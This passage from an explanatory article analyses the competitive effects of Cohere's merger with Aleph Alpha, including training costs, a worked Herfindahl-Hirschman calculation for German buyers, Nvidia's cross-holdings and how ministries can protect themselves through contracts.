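That training cost is an eighth of Aleph Alpha's 2025 revenue, but it excludes salaries, failed experiments and data preparation, which could cost several times as much. Even so, a company of Aleph Alpha's size can afford to train a useful model, though not to keep up with the frontier, where the standard rises every few months.

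Free open-weight models make it easier to start an AI company, but they also give companies less reason to train their own models. Character.AI could keep its chatbot running after Google hired its founders because it could adapt other developers' models. A second-tier developer can therefore stop developing models without merging or closing down.

The number of companies training general models may fall even as more companies sell AI products. This may be an improvement for a bank that only wants a good assistant, but it is worse for a government that wants several independent sources of models, especially if many of the new products depend on the same few Chinese or American models.

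### What happens to competition

Cohere and Aleph Alpha may have competed very little before the merger, because they sold mostly on different continents. Whether the merger harms customers depends mainly on which other suppliers a German buyer would accept.

Competition authorities often use a simple measure of concentration. They square each company's market share in percent and add up the results. If two companies with shares *a* and *b* merge, the total rises by:

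(*a* + *b*)² − *a*² − *b*² = 2*ab*

If German organisations choose among all AI assistants, and Aleph Alpha has 6 percent of that market and Cohere 4 percent, the merger raises the Herfindahl-Hirschman index by 48 points. Under the European Commission's 2004 merger guidelines, a rise of less than 150 is usually no cause for concern, even in a concentrated market.

A ministry might exclude American and Chinese suppliers and want a company that trains its own models. If Aleph Alpha had 40 percent of this much smaller market, Cohere 20, Mistral 30 and others 10, the merger would raise the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a measure of market concentration, by 1,600 points. These shares are invented, but they show how the companies' sales argument could count against them, because a more convincing case that no American product can replace theirs also makes the merger look more like a loss of competition.

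A ministry with strict requirements had three obvious candidates before the merger and will have two afterwards. If it gets only two bids, each bidder can guess who its competitor is, and the weaker one has less reason to cut its price. Buyers that want an EU-owned supplier lose more, because Aleph Alpha met that condition and Cohere doesn't. Mistral would be the only large developer left for them.

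The deal's effect on competition depends on what would have happened without it. Buyers have lost a real competitor if Aleph Alpha would have recovered under Schwarz Group's ownership, but very little if it would have stopped selling models, as AI21 did. Its revenue was still growing and it had produced Kolibri, so it would probably have stayed in the market for a few years, perhaps selling software that ran other developers' models.

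The merger also adds only about an eighth to Cohere's revenue, which changes little in its competition with Microsoft or OpenAI. The new funding is far more likely than the merger to make Cohere a stronger competitor. The merger helps mostly in Germany, if officials who would have dismissed Cohere as a Canadian company now invite it to bid.

Nvidia has invested in Cohere, Mistral, Reka and AI21, and it sells chips to much of the industry. As a shareholder in several rivals, it may prefer that they don't compete too hard on price. But it also has a reason to keep many developers in business, since Amazon and Google are designing chips to replace Nvidia's. The second interest seems stronger for now, and it may be one reason second-tier developers can still raise money.

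Aleph Alpha's customers should worry most that Cohere might stop letting them use competing developers' models in PhariaAI, but they can partly protect themselves. A ministry that signs a contract now could require Cohere to keep that option for the length of the contract. Then, if Cohere's own model falls behind or becomes too expensive, the ministry can switch to one of Mistral's without replacing the rest of the system.
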